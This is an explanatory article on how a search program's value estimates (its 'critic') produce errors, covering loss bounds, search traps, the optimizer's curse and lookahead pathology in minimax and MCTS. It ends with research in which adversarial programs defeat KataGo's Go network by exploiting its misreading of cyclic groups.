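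Exact chess values are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so two moves are either equal or at least 1 apart. A critic whose error was below 0.5 in every position would therefore never choose a move that gives up a win or a draw, at any search depth. Real critics do not meet this standard. If White has a bishop and a rook's pawn against a bare king, the position can be a draw when the bishop cannot control the promotion square, but a piece count puts White 400 centipawns ahead. Under the conversion Schultz and colleagues use, even 300 centipawns means a 75% chance of winning, or 0.5 on this scale.

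### Biases that no longer cancel

In the toy tree, a critic that was 3 points too pessimistic made White settle for a tie. An optimistic critic can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a game is scored by the final margin, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with 0 for a tie. White can force a tie at once or continue to an unfinished position with a true value of −0.2. A critic that is 0.3 too optimistic scores that position at +0.1, so White turns down the tie and loses 0.2.

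A critic that is too optimistic by c makes White choose an unfinished position over a guaranteed tie whenever the position's true value is above −c. If the critic is too pessimistic by c, White takes the tie even when the alternative is worth almost c. Searching deeper doesn't help while the alternative remains unfinished, because the program is still comparing an exact value with a biased one. Some chess programmers add an optimistic bias on purpose, called "contempt", so that their program avoids draws against weaker opponents.

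A critic can also overrate whichever side is to move. Suppose it scores that side 0.2 too high and White is to move at the root. From White's point of view, leaf scores are then 0.2 too high at even depths, where White is to move, and 0.2 too low at odd depths, where Black is. If all the leaves are at the same depth, their scores shift equally and the chosen move stays the same, although the bias changes the root value by 0.4 each time the search goes one ply deeper.

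With leaves at both odd and even depths, the bias can change the move:

| White's move | Depth of the leaf | True value | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 plies | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 3 plies | 0.3 | 0.1 |

White plays A and loses 0.3. A bias of b towards the side to move can reverse the order of any two moves whose values differ by less than 2b, just as any other error of size b can.

Many searches have leaves at different depths. Shannon's method of playing out exchanges before scoring a position makes some lines longer than others, and ordinary MCTS grows its tree unevenly. Guo and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem for unfinished lines by playing H full moves in every simulation before the critic scores the position. Lines where the game ends earlier still get exact values, without the critic's bias.

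### From one decision to a whole run of play

The results so far limit the loss from one decision, but a program makes many decisions in a row. Most theory about the total loss concerns a single agent that collects discounted rewards and knows exactly what each action does. For an agent that searches one step ahead, *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), a paper on robot control, quotes the limit

2γε/(1 − γ),

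where ε is the critic's worst-case error. Each decision can lose up to 2γε, and the formula is the discounted sum of those losses. In some tasks the loss reaches this limit exactly.

For a search of H steps, the same paper gives a bound of 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ). *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) proves a more general bound that reduces to this one when the agent's model of the task is exact and its search finds the best plan. The proof assumes that the agent carries out all H steps of a plan before it searches again. Each block of H steps loses at most 2γᴴε, because the critic can overrate the chosen plan by up to γᴴε and underrate the best one by up to the same amount. Each block starts H steps after the previous one, so its loss is discounted by another factor of γᴴ. The total loss is therefore at most 2γᴴε(1 + γᴴ + γ²ᴴ + …), which equals 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ).

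Most planners find the best plan of a given length, carry out only its first action, and then search again. Bertsekas (2024) describes this method in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* and notes that AlphaZero has a very similar design. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* states its H-step bound for this method, but the bound fails for it when H is 2 or more.

For example, an agent stands at a gate and loses δ for each step it waits. Leaving and every later step give a reward of 0, so the true value is 0 everywhere. The critic is correct except at two positions. It scores the position H − 1 steps beyond the gate as +ε and the position H steps beyond it as −ε.

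If the agent leaves now, the search ends H steps beyond the gate, and the plan scores −γᴴε. If it waits once and then leaves, the search ends one position earlier, and the plan scores −δ + γᴴε. When the fee δ is slightly below 2γᴴε, the agent waits. Each new search gives the same two scores, so it waits forever. Its total loss is δ/(1 − γ), which approaches 2γᴴε/(1 − γ) as δ approaches 2γᴴε. If the agent had carried out its whole plan, it would have incurred the fee once and left.

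No agent that searches again after every step can lose more than 2γᴴε/(1 − γ). *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that an H-step search chooses the same action as a one-step search whose values have already gone through H − 1 backups. Those backups reduce the critic's error to at most γᴴ⁻¹ε, and putting this into the one-step limit gives the result. The difference between the two procedures is large when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1:

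| Search depth H | Limit if the agent carries out all H steps | Limit if it searches again after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 18.1 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 12.1 |

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, no player can lose more than 2, so most of these limits are too large to be useful to a game programmer. An error of 0.1 is also unrealistic for some critics. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic's estimates in a robot planner called TD-MPC2 with the rewards that the planner's own policy earned. The estimates were 15% too high in a simple balancing task and 2,159% too high in a task where a humanoid robot has to run.

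Both limits grow without bound as γ approaches 1. In an undiscounted task with no fixed end, the agent at the gate would accumulate cost forever. Bertsekas gives a condition that keeps the total cost finite: in every position, the critic's estimate of the remaining cost must be at least as high as the estimate from a one-step search with the same critic. The gate example violates this condition one step before the underrated position. The condition holds if the critic's estimates are the true costs of following a fixed policy with a finite total cost, so such a policy can safely serve as the basis for a critic.

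### Games of fixed length

When the number of decisions is fixed, the total loss stays finite without a discount. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) gives the simplest bound for one-step search, where each decision can lose up to 2ε, so N decisions can lose up to 2Nε. The same bound applies to White's moves against an opponent, because no Black reply can take White below the minimax value of the position.

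Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, show how this loss falls with depth for one agent with an exact model. If the task has T steps and the agent searches up to h steps ahead, the total loss is at most

(2T/h)·ε.

The program stores values only at every h-th step and computes each one by searching h steps ahead to the next stored values. Here ε is the largest error that one of these updates can add, not the critic's distance from the true value. There are T/h updates, so the stored values can differ from the true values by up to (T/h)ε, and choosing actions with them can lose the same amount again.

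With T = 40 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.8 at h = 1, 0.08 at h = 10 and 0.04 at h = 20. Doubling the depth halves the limit, whereas a discount would shrink the critic's term exponentially with depth. A slightly more careful count gives 2(T/h − 1)ε, because the agent never uses the stored value of the starting position to choose an action. This limit is zero when h = T, because the search then reaches the end of the game.

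The 1/h rate depends on how the agent uses its searches. Between two stored steps, Efroni and colleagues' agent searches only as far as the next stored step, so its lookahead shrinks from h steps to one and then starts again at h. When actions have predictable results, the agent in effect carries out one plan per h-step block. An agent that always searches h steps ahead with a fixed critic can lose up to 2ε₀ at every decision until the end comes within range, for a total of up to 2(T − h)ε₀. This limit is 0.6 for T = 40, h = 10 and ε₀ = 0.01. In the gate example, with γ = 1 and a time limit, the loss can be made arbitrarily close to the limit.

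Chess programs usually search again on every move, so the weaker limit applies to them, but they perform much better than it implies. Bertsekas reports a common view that long lookahead has contributed more to the success of programs such as AlphaZero and Stockfish than their trained critics have. The worst case would require a critic's errors to line up with the search depth on move after move, as they do at the gate. Deeper chess searches also find more checkmates and forced wins of material, which the bounds for a general critic leave out.

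### Search traps

A chess position can look even but be lost because of a single reply. A critic that scores it as a draw is wrong by 1, half the scale from loss to win, so ε₀ is very large for almost any chess critic. Only a search that finds the reply and follows it far enough can correct the score.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a position a level-k search trap if a player has just moved into it and the opponent can now force a win within k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before that move always finds the trap. In the 200 grandmaster games they examined, about 12% of positions after 47 plies offered at least one move into a trap of level 5 or less. This figure counts opportunities to blunder, and the grandmasters may have avoided most of them.

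They then tested UCT, the form of MCTS with the logarithmic exploration bonus, on positions with traps of different levels. UCT could examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. The results for one board at each level were:

| Trap level | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap move | True value of the trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
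| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | −1 |

At level 5, UCT valued its best move only 0.01 above the losing one. If the best move holds a draw, the true gap is 1, and UCT reduced it by 0.99 by valuing the losing move 0.934 too high and the best move 0.056 too low. Slightly larger errors would have made UCT choose the losing move here, though four boards are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

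More simulations did not reliably solve the problem. Ramanujan and colleagues also started UCT inside the trap, so that every simulation passed through the lost position, and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. At level 3, its value estimate soon fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7, the estimate stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 win. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time more than five plies deep, and in the level-7 trap it spent nearly 95% more than seven plies deep, so most of its search was past the point where the game was decided. More simulations cannot help if a pruner has removed the opponent's winning reply.

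Other programs have coped better with traps. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that simple playout rules seemed to be enough to handle traps in Breakthrough, a board game in which each side races to get a piece to the far edge. These rules included preferring good captures and moves that immediately win or prevent a loss. An efficient program with MCTS-Solver handled shallow traps even with random playouts. Baier and Winands write that AlphaZero's trained critic appears to avoid traps surprisingly well, but they still consider MCTS more vulnerable than alpha-beta search with any given critic.

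Exact values for finished games help less against what *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) calls soft traps, which it finds pervasive even in grandmaster chess. A soft trap puts a player at a serious disadvantage, such as being a piece down, without immediately losing the game. The checkmate may be 30 moves away, so MCTS-Solver has no terminal position from which to prove the loss. The search has to find the damaging reply, and the critic then has to score the resulting position as bad for the player who fell into the trap.

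## How random evaluation errors combine on the way up the tree

A worst-case bound assumes that the critic's errors fall where they do the most harm. Random errors may cancel or build up, depending on the backup rule. Suppose the critic's score for each leaf is the true value plus an independent random error with mean zero. An average of many such scores is more accurate than a single score. A maximum tends to be too high, because the leaf with the highest score is often one that the critic has overrated.

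### What averaging cancels and what it misses

If each error has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging over 100 leaves therefore reduces a critic's typical error from 200 centipawns to 20. Ordinary MCTS reduces errors this way because its backup is a running average of simulation results, as *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (2026) points out. However, the average undervalues a position for the player to move until the visits concentrate on the best move, as Coulom explains in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*.

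Averaging can also reverse a choice even when the critic ranks every leaf correctly, which cannot happen in pure minimax. Suppose White chooses between A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The leaves are worth 0.5 and 0.5 to White after A, and 0.9 and 0.0 after B. If the search visits each reply equally often, the averages are 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B, so White plays A. If the critic instead reports the cube of each true value, the leaves stay in the same order, but the averages become 0.125 and 0.36, so White plays B. Minimax chooses A in both cases because Black's better reply to B leaves White with 0.

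More simulations eventually correct this mistake, but the search must concentrate its visits more when it uses the distorted critic. B looks better than A if more than 56% of the visits to B go to the reply worth 0.9 under the true values, or more than 17% under the cubed values. In a game with dice, the correct backup is the average over the possible rolls, so more simulations may not help. If A and B each led to a roll with two equally likely results, the distorted critic would make White prefer B however long the search ran.

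Random playouts rely on averaging, and good playouts are hard to recognise from their individual mistakes. If a blunder is a move that turns a win into a loss, a playout with an even number of blunders still ends with the right winner. In *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, Fernando and Müller tested whether more playouts with even blunder counts meant stronger play by removing one rule at a time from the playouts of the Go program Fuego. Without the rule for defending stones against immediate capture, 85 of 100 test games had an even number of blunders, compared with 72 under the default rules. Yet the full search using these playouts won only 18% of its games against the default version.

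The test games started from an empty board, so their positions differed from those at the bottom of a search tree. In some games, both sides also missed the same vital move many times in a row, which left the final count of blunders to chance. Fernando and Müller hypothesize that playouts need to be unbiased more than they need to be accurate. The arithmetic of averages supports this, since extra playouts reduce random variation but not a bias they share.

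### The optimizer's curse

Suppose White has ten moves of equal true value, and the critic scores each with an independent, normally distributed error. The highest of the ten scores is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, even though each score is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect never goes the other way. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Write v for true values and v̂ for estimates. Then

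v̂(a) − v(a) ≥ v̂(a) − v(b) ≥ v̂(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because b is at least as good as a, and the second because a has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error in the estimate of b. Its average is zero, because b is the best option whatever the estimates are. The average overestimate of the chosen option is therefore at least zero.

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum of n normal errors, in standard deviations, by

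(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

This gives about 1.5 for 10 options, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

When all the options are equally good, White can't choose wrongly, so the overestimate causes a root value error but no decision loss. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values. All amounts are in standard deviations of the critic's error.

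| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, White chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least one standard deviation each time, so the average decision loss is at least 0.27. The original 2006 paper reported an overestimate of only 0.22 at this gap because of a simulation error. Ben-Haim's notes still show the old figures.

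Choosing the option with the highest score leads to less overestimation when the scoring errors are positively correlated. For example, two equally good options might each be scored one point too high or one point too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the higher score is half a point too high on average. If both errors always have the same sign, the average overestimate is zero.

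In a game tree, the opponent's choices bias the score in the other direction. Black picks the reply with the lowest score, which is often one that the critic has underrated from White's side. Suppose White has ten moves, Black has ten replies to each, and all 100 leaves are worth 0. Black's choices make each of White's moves look 1.54 standard deviations too bad on average. White then picks the move with the highest score, which offsets about half of this bias and gives a median root value of −0.72 standard deviations.

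This pessimism grows with the number of replies Black has, so it can distort the comparison between moves. With critic errors of 100 centipawns, a check that allows two replies looks about 56 centipawns too bad, while a quiet move that allows 30 replies looks about 204 too bad. A search two plies deep would therefore favour the check by nearly 150 centipawns even if the two moves were equally good. In practice the bias should be smaller, because the critic's errors after different replies to the same move are usually correlated.

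### Backups between the average and the maximum

Coulom measured the effects of both backups in Crazy Stone, a 9×9 Go program that used random playouts as its critic. He took 1,500 positions from the program's self-play games. For each one, he compared the value from a given number of simulations with the value from a search twice as long.

| Simulations | Mean error of the average, in points | Mean error of the maximum, in points | Typical error of the average | Typical error of the maximum |
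|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | 6.44 | 41.70 |
| 4,096 | −1.55 | +3.33 | 2.84 | 4.48 |
| 65,536 | −0.50 | +0.23 | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | 1.85 | 1.49 |

The typical error is the root mean square, which counts errors in both directions. At 128 simulations, the maximum overestimates by 37 points, nearly half of the 81 points on the board, so it is too inaccurate to use. The maximum becomes the more accurate backup only at around 65,000 simulations, when each move has enough visits for its average to be reliable.

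Crazy Stone used a mixture of the average and the value of the most visited move. The mixture's typical error was 5.29 points at 128 simulations and 1.39 at 262,144, lower than that of either simple backup. The comparison somewhat favours the mixture, because the longer searches that served as the standard also used it.

A power mean is a more systematic compromise, which *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) proposes. If a move has received a share xₐ of the visits and has the value qₐ, the position's value is

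(Σ xₐ · qₐᵐ)^(1/m).

The power mean equals the ordinary average at m = 1 and approaches the maximum as m grows. For two equally visited moves worth 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.70 at m = 1, 0.73 at m = 2 and 0.83 at m = 8. Researchers are still studying which backup to use, and *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) extends the power mean to searches that store positions in a graph instead of a tree.

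Another approach backs up a whole probability distribution for each position. Coulom objects that such methods have to assume some independence between the distributions, but a reply that refutes one move often refutes others too.

### Why deeper minimax search can choose worse moves

Around 1980, Dana Nau, Donald Beal and Judea Pearl studied model games in which minimax chose worse moves the deeper it searched, an effect called minimax pathology or lookahead pathology. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, attributes the effect to minimax computing the maximum of estimates instead of an estimate of the maximum, which he calls "a cardinal sin of statistics".

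The simplest model is a tree in which every position is either won or lost and each player always has two moves. Let p be the chance that a position is lost for the player about to move. That player loses only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the two results are independent, the chance of a lost position one ply higher is

p′ = (1 − p)².

The value p = (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382, stays the same from ply to ply. Any other starting value moves away from it. At each ply, a small deviation changes sign and grows by a factor of 2(1 − p), about 1.24, so after ten plies it is roughly eight times as large.

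Suppose 38.2% of the leaves are truly lost, but the critic marks 39.2% as lost. The search then scores 47% of positions as lost ten plies above the leaves and 93% as lost 20 plies above them, although the true share is still 38.2%. By that point, the small bias at the leaves has removed almost all the information about who is winning from the search's scores.

Mistakes that balance out across the leaves grow at the same rate. A lost position looks won if either of the two positions after it is misjudged, so its error rate is about twice theirs. A won position has only one winning move 76% of the time, and misjudging that move makes the position look lost. If both moves win, both would have to be misjudged, which is rare. Two plies therefore multiply the error rate by 2 × 0.76, or about 1.53, which is again 1.24 per ply. If the critic misjudges 1% of leaves, the search misjudges roughly 8%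 of positions ten plies up.

This is consistent with the rule that undiscounted minimax never increases the worst-case error. Mistaking a win for a loss is an error of the same size at the root as at a leaf, but such errors are more common near the root. According to *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004), the chance of choosing the wrong move out of two approaches one half as the depth grows, so a very deep search does little better than choosing at random.

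The growth is faster when players have more moves. With b moves per position, the stable value solves (1 − p)ᵇ = p, and each ply multiplies small deviations from it by bp/(1 − p). This factor is about 2.0 for ten moves and 2.7 for 35. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) lists the stable values. In a later paper, Nau proved that for critics with certain properties, every game tree is pathological if the number of moves per position is constant and large enough.

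Nau showed the effect in a playable game invented by Pearl. The players start with a board of random ones and zeros and take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half. When one square is left, the player who moved last wins if it contains a one. Nau's critic counted the ones on the remaining board. He calculated how often a search finds the winning move when one move wins and the other loses.

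He then simulated a second game with the same moves and the same critic but a different starting board. In this game, each branch of the tree gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a square contains a one if the values on the path to it have a positive sum. Neighbouring positions share most of their path, so they tend to have similar values. With 14 plies left to play, the results were:

| Search depth in plies | Correct choices in Pearl's game | Correct choices with related positions |
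|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 6 | 57% | 95% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a 12-ply search was no better than a coin toss. Searching one ply deeper gave a perfect choice, because the result could then be computed exactly.

### Why most real games escape

The earliest explanation for why deep search works in chess was that neighbouring positions are similar. A chess move changes only a small part of the position, so a strong position tends to have strong successors. A won position therefore often has several winning moves, and the critic has to misjudge all of them before the position looks lost. Nau's second game supports this explanation, since deeper search helped there even though the rules and the critic were the same as in the first.

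Pearl considered early endings more important. According to Abramson, Pearl calculated that a critic avoids pathology only if its accuracy improves by more than 50% with each extra ply. Few critics improve that fast by themselves, but many games can end early, and a deeper search reaches more of these endings, whose values are exact.

Abramson tested this in Pearl's game, where every line has the same length, so no game ends early. He gave the critic a few patterns that guarantee a win, such as a full row of ones, so that it could score some unfinished positions exactly. One player searched to various depths while the opponent looked only one move ahead, on 100 random boards for each depth. The patterns removed the pathology in every setting where the plain count of ones had shown it. They also helped in a smaller game where the plain count showed no pathology. A player searching ten plies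 of a 12-ply game won 66 games with the plain count and 90 with the patterns.

A critic that becomes more accurate near the end of the game may not be enough to prevent pathology. In Pearl's game, Nau's critic chose correctly 59% of the time with 15 plies left and 95% with three left, but the search was still pathological. *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) reached a more favourable result for positions with real-number values instead of only wins and losses. When its model represented the critic's errors realistically, deeper searches made fewer mistakes, without requiring any other special property of the game.

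The number of different values matters because minimax brings scores closer together. It discards low scores when it takes a maximum and high ones when it takes a minimum. Luštrek (2008) explains in *Pathology in heuristic search* that if the scale has few steps, only two values are left after several plies, and the search then behaves like the pathological win-loss model. The reduction to two values happens faster when each position has more moves. A language model that grades positions on a five-point scale would therefore be a riskier critic for deep search than one that gives equally accurate scores in centipawns.

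Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007), in *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, varied three of these factors together and found that pathology increased with the number of moves and decreased with finer values and more similar neighbours.

In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied the chess endgame of king and rook against king and found that related positions and plentiful chances to blunder were not sufficient to explain why minimax works. They also found that minimax biases the root value when the critic is noisy, and argued that this bias had hidden the benefit of search in earlier studies. If a study measures only the error in the root value, the bias makes search look harmful, even when it shifts the values of all the moves together and search chooses better moves.

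Pathology does occur in real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations where deeper search hurt in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. The 8-puzzle has no opponent, so alternation between maximum and minimum can't be the only cause. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) also discusses the problem for a single agent looking for a route. However, *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes pathology as infrequent in practice.

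### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS can also choose worse moves when it searches more. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, built artificial games in which every position is won or lost. A player in a won position has one move that is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses it with probability κ, the critical rate (written γ in the paper, but unrelated to discounting). The moves that keep the win range from all of them at κ = 0 to only one at κ = 1.

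To see whether such games resemble chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to examine sets of about 20,000 positions, taken 10 or 36 plies into a game. In about 40–50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move gave up the advantage. At 36 plies, most positions had a critical rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. These figures probably overstate how unforgiving chess is, because they treat any advantage, however small, as a win. In a level position, a slight inaccuracy could therefore count as a losing move.

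Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting, most of them 50 plies long, and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. For each won position in the artificial game, the critic's score was drawn at random from the scores that Stockfish, without search, had given to won chess positions. Lost positions were scored in the same way, using Stockfish's scores for lost chess positions. The scores were therefore finely graded and realistically distributed, but the errors at neighbouring leaves were independent. They then divided the accuracy at each budget by the accuracy at 10 simulations, so a ratio below 1 meant that more search had reduced accuracy.

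At κ = 1, UCT was pathological for every number of moves, exploration constant and critic tested. The pathology persisted in games of 200 and 2,000 plies, and with critic scores taken from an Othello program. At κ = 0.9 it was clearest with many moves and strong exploration, and at κ = 0.5 it almost disappeared.

A simple calculation explains much of this pattern. In a game with b moves per position, the average share of a winning player's moves that keep the win is

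w = 1 − κ(1 − 1/b).

The share of won positions below the right move at the root differs from the share below a wrong one, but this difference shrinks by a factor of w at each ply. With two moves and κ = 1, it halves at each ply and is about a thousandth after ten.

Averaging over all the leaves at a given depth also reduces the critic's random error, by a factor of √b per ply, because each ply has b times as many leaves as the one before. If w√b is less than 1, the difference shrinks faster than the noise, so a deeper average is less reliable. With two moves this happens when κ is above 0.59, and with ten moves when it is above 0.76. Both thresholds lie between the settings where Nguyen and Ramanujan found little pathology and those where they found a lot. UCT can do better than this calculation suggests, because it concentrates its visits on good moves, but strong exploration brings it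 closer to a plain average.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT can be pathological even with a perfect critic. At κ = 1, this happens with N simulations if the exploration constant is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)). A constant this large makes UCT visit all moves almost equally, so the average scores below good and bad moves become nearly the same. For 1,000 simulations the theorem requires a constant of about 8,500, whereas the usual choice is √2, so the theorem alone has little bearing on practical programs. In the experiments, however, pathology appeared at much smaller constants.

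The paper's formula for the share of won positions has an exponent that is too large by two, so for two moves and κ = 1 it gives a share of 150% at the root. This mistake doesn't affect the limit at great depth, on which the proof depends.

Alpha-beta search was also pathological in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above, even though the critic's scores were finely graded. Fine grading therefore does not prevent pathology when neighbouring positions have unrelated values and the critic's errors are independent. UCT showed little or no pathology in Pearl's game, the standard example of minimax pathology, but memory limits restricted that test to small trees, with either two moves per position and 20 plies or five moves per position and 8 plies.

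Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open how often MCTS behaves this way in chess or Go. A real critic tends to make similar errors in similar positions, so averaging over neighbouring leaves cancels less of the error than it did in their games. The values of real positions are also more closely related, which keeps the difference between good and bad moves visible at greater depth.

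## Systematic errors that search seeks out

When a critic makes the same mistake in many similar positions, search can fail to average it out and even make its effect worse. Search favours lines that score well, so it can keep returning to the kind of position the critic overrates, and an opponent can steer the game there on purpose. The damage varies widely between a Go program under attack, a program that picks teams for a video game, and agents that control simulated robots.

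### An attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program with public code. Its neural network has a policy head, which gives each move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning and serves as the critic in MCTS. The network learned from games that KataGo played against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

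The adversary played ordinary legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights, and the network stayed fixed while the adversary learned. The adversary also used MCTS, but on KataGo's turns in the search tree, it sampled a move from KataGo's policy head instead of looking for the best reply. It could therefore plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo was likely to make, whereas minimax search is based on the opponent's best reply.

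The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After its last move, KataGo's critic put its chance of winning above 99.5%, although it won only 1.2% of these games. A little search was enough to remove this weakness, and the attack no longer worked once KataGo used 32 visits (simulations) per move. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing and trained a new adversary against the protected version. The new attack survived far more search:

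| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 games |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| Without the passing rule | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Without the passing rule | 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| Without the passing rule | 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

Without search, KataGo plays directly from its policy head, so the first row doesn't test the critic. The difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, with only 50 games each, but both are clearly below 97.3%. More search therefore helps, but at 10 million visits KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

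Wang and colleagues let the public play the adversary on a Go server, where it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games. It beats KataGo by exploiting a single kind of mistake. In Go, connected stones form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, called a cyclic group. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

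Wang and colleagues confirmed that the ring causes the error. They broke the ring in a real position by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports a theory from KataGo's creator, David Wu, that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but not for groups that form a loop.

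Other Go programs make the same error. Without retraining, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both programs that even the best human players almost never beat. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a custom version of KataGo, the strongest program then available on the server where they played.

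### Why search finds the capture too late

KataGo usually makes its losing move several moves before the capture. Nearly all the positions in between contain the same ring of stones that can no longer be saved, so the critic overrates nearly all of them. Its score drops only in lines that reach the capture or come within a move of it.

A few such lines would be enough to change KataGo's choice. Suppose the critic scores the move that saves the ring at 0.98 and a move elsewhere at 0.99, and a simulation that reaches the capture returns 0. The second move's average then drops below 0.98 once slightly more than 1% of its simulations reach the capture. Finding the capture is harder, because the policy head also misses the danger, as the games without search show, and KataGo's search spends fewer visits on moves to which the policy head gives a low probability. Each extra ply before the capture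 also multiplies the number of lines to search.

The adversary learned to delay the capture when it trained against more search. Wang and colleagues took 25 of its wins against KataGo with little search and 25 against KataGo with 10 million visits, and found the last move in each game at which KataGo could still have won. Counting moves by both players, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after that move in the games with little search and 8.4 moves after it in the games with 10 million visits.

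They also took ten decisive positions that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and searched them again with larger budgets. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. But in five positions from games lost with 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after 1 billion. An unlimited search would find the capture, but no practical budget guarantees finding it.

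### Defences from 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with cyclic groups as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences, each against newly trained adversaries.

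| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic groups, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| Practice on cyclic groups, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on cyclic groups, May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| More practice, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| More practice, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
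| Nine rounds of attack and defence | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that led the study. The adversaries in the table differ, so the results can't be used to rank the defences, but each defended network still lost many games to an opponent trained against it.

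The nine-round defence made KataGo harder to attack but did not prevent attacks. Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of its games, although its training used about a quarter as much computing power as the network's. Another new adversary, trained without access to the intermediate networks, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

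Researchers used the vision transformer to test whether the network's design caused the vulnerability to cyclic attacks. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through small overlapping patches, so it might fail to recognise a large ring. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it also lost to cyclic attacks.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains why training on some cyclic groups does not protect against others. The size of the ring, the liberties of each group and the state of the stones inside can combine in an enormous number of ways, and an adversary needs to find only one that still works. These positions are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to them.

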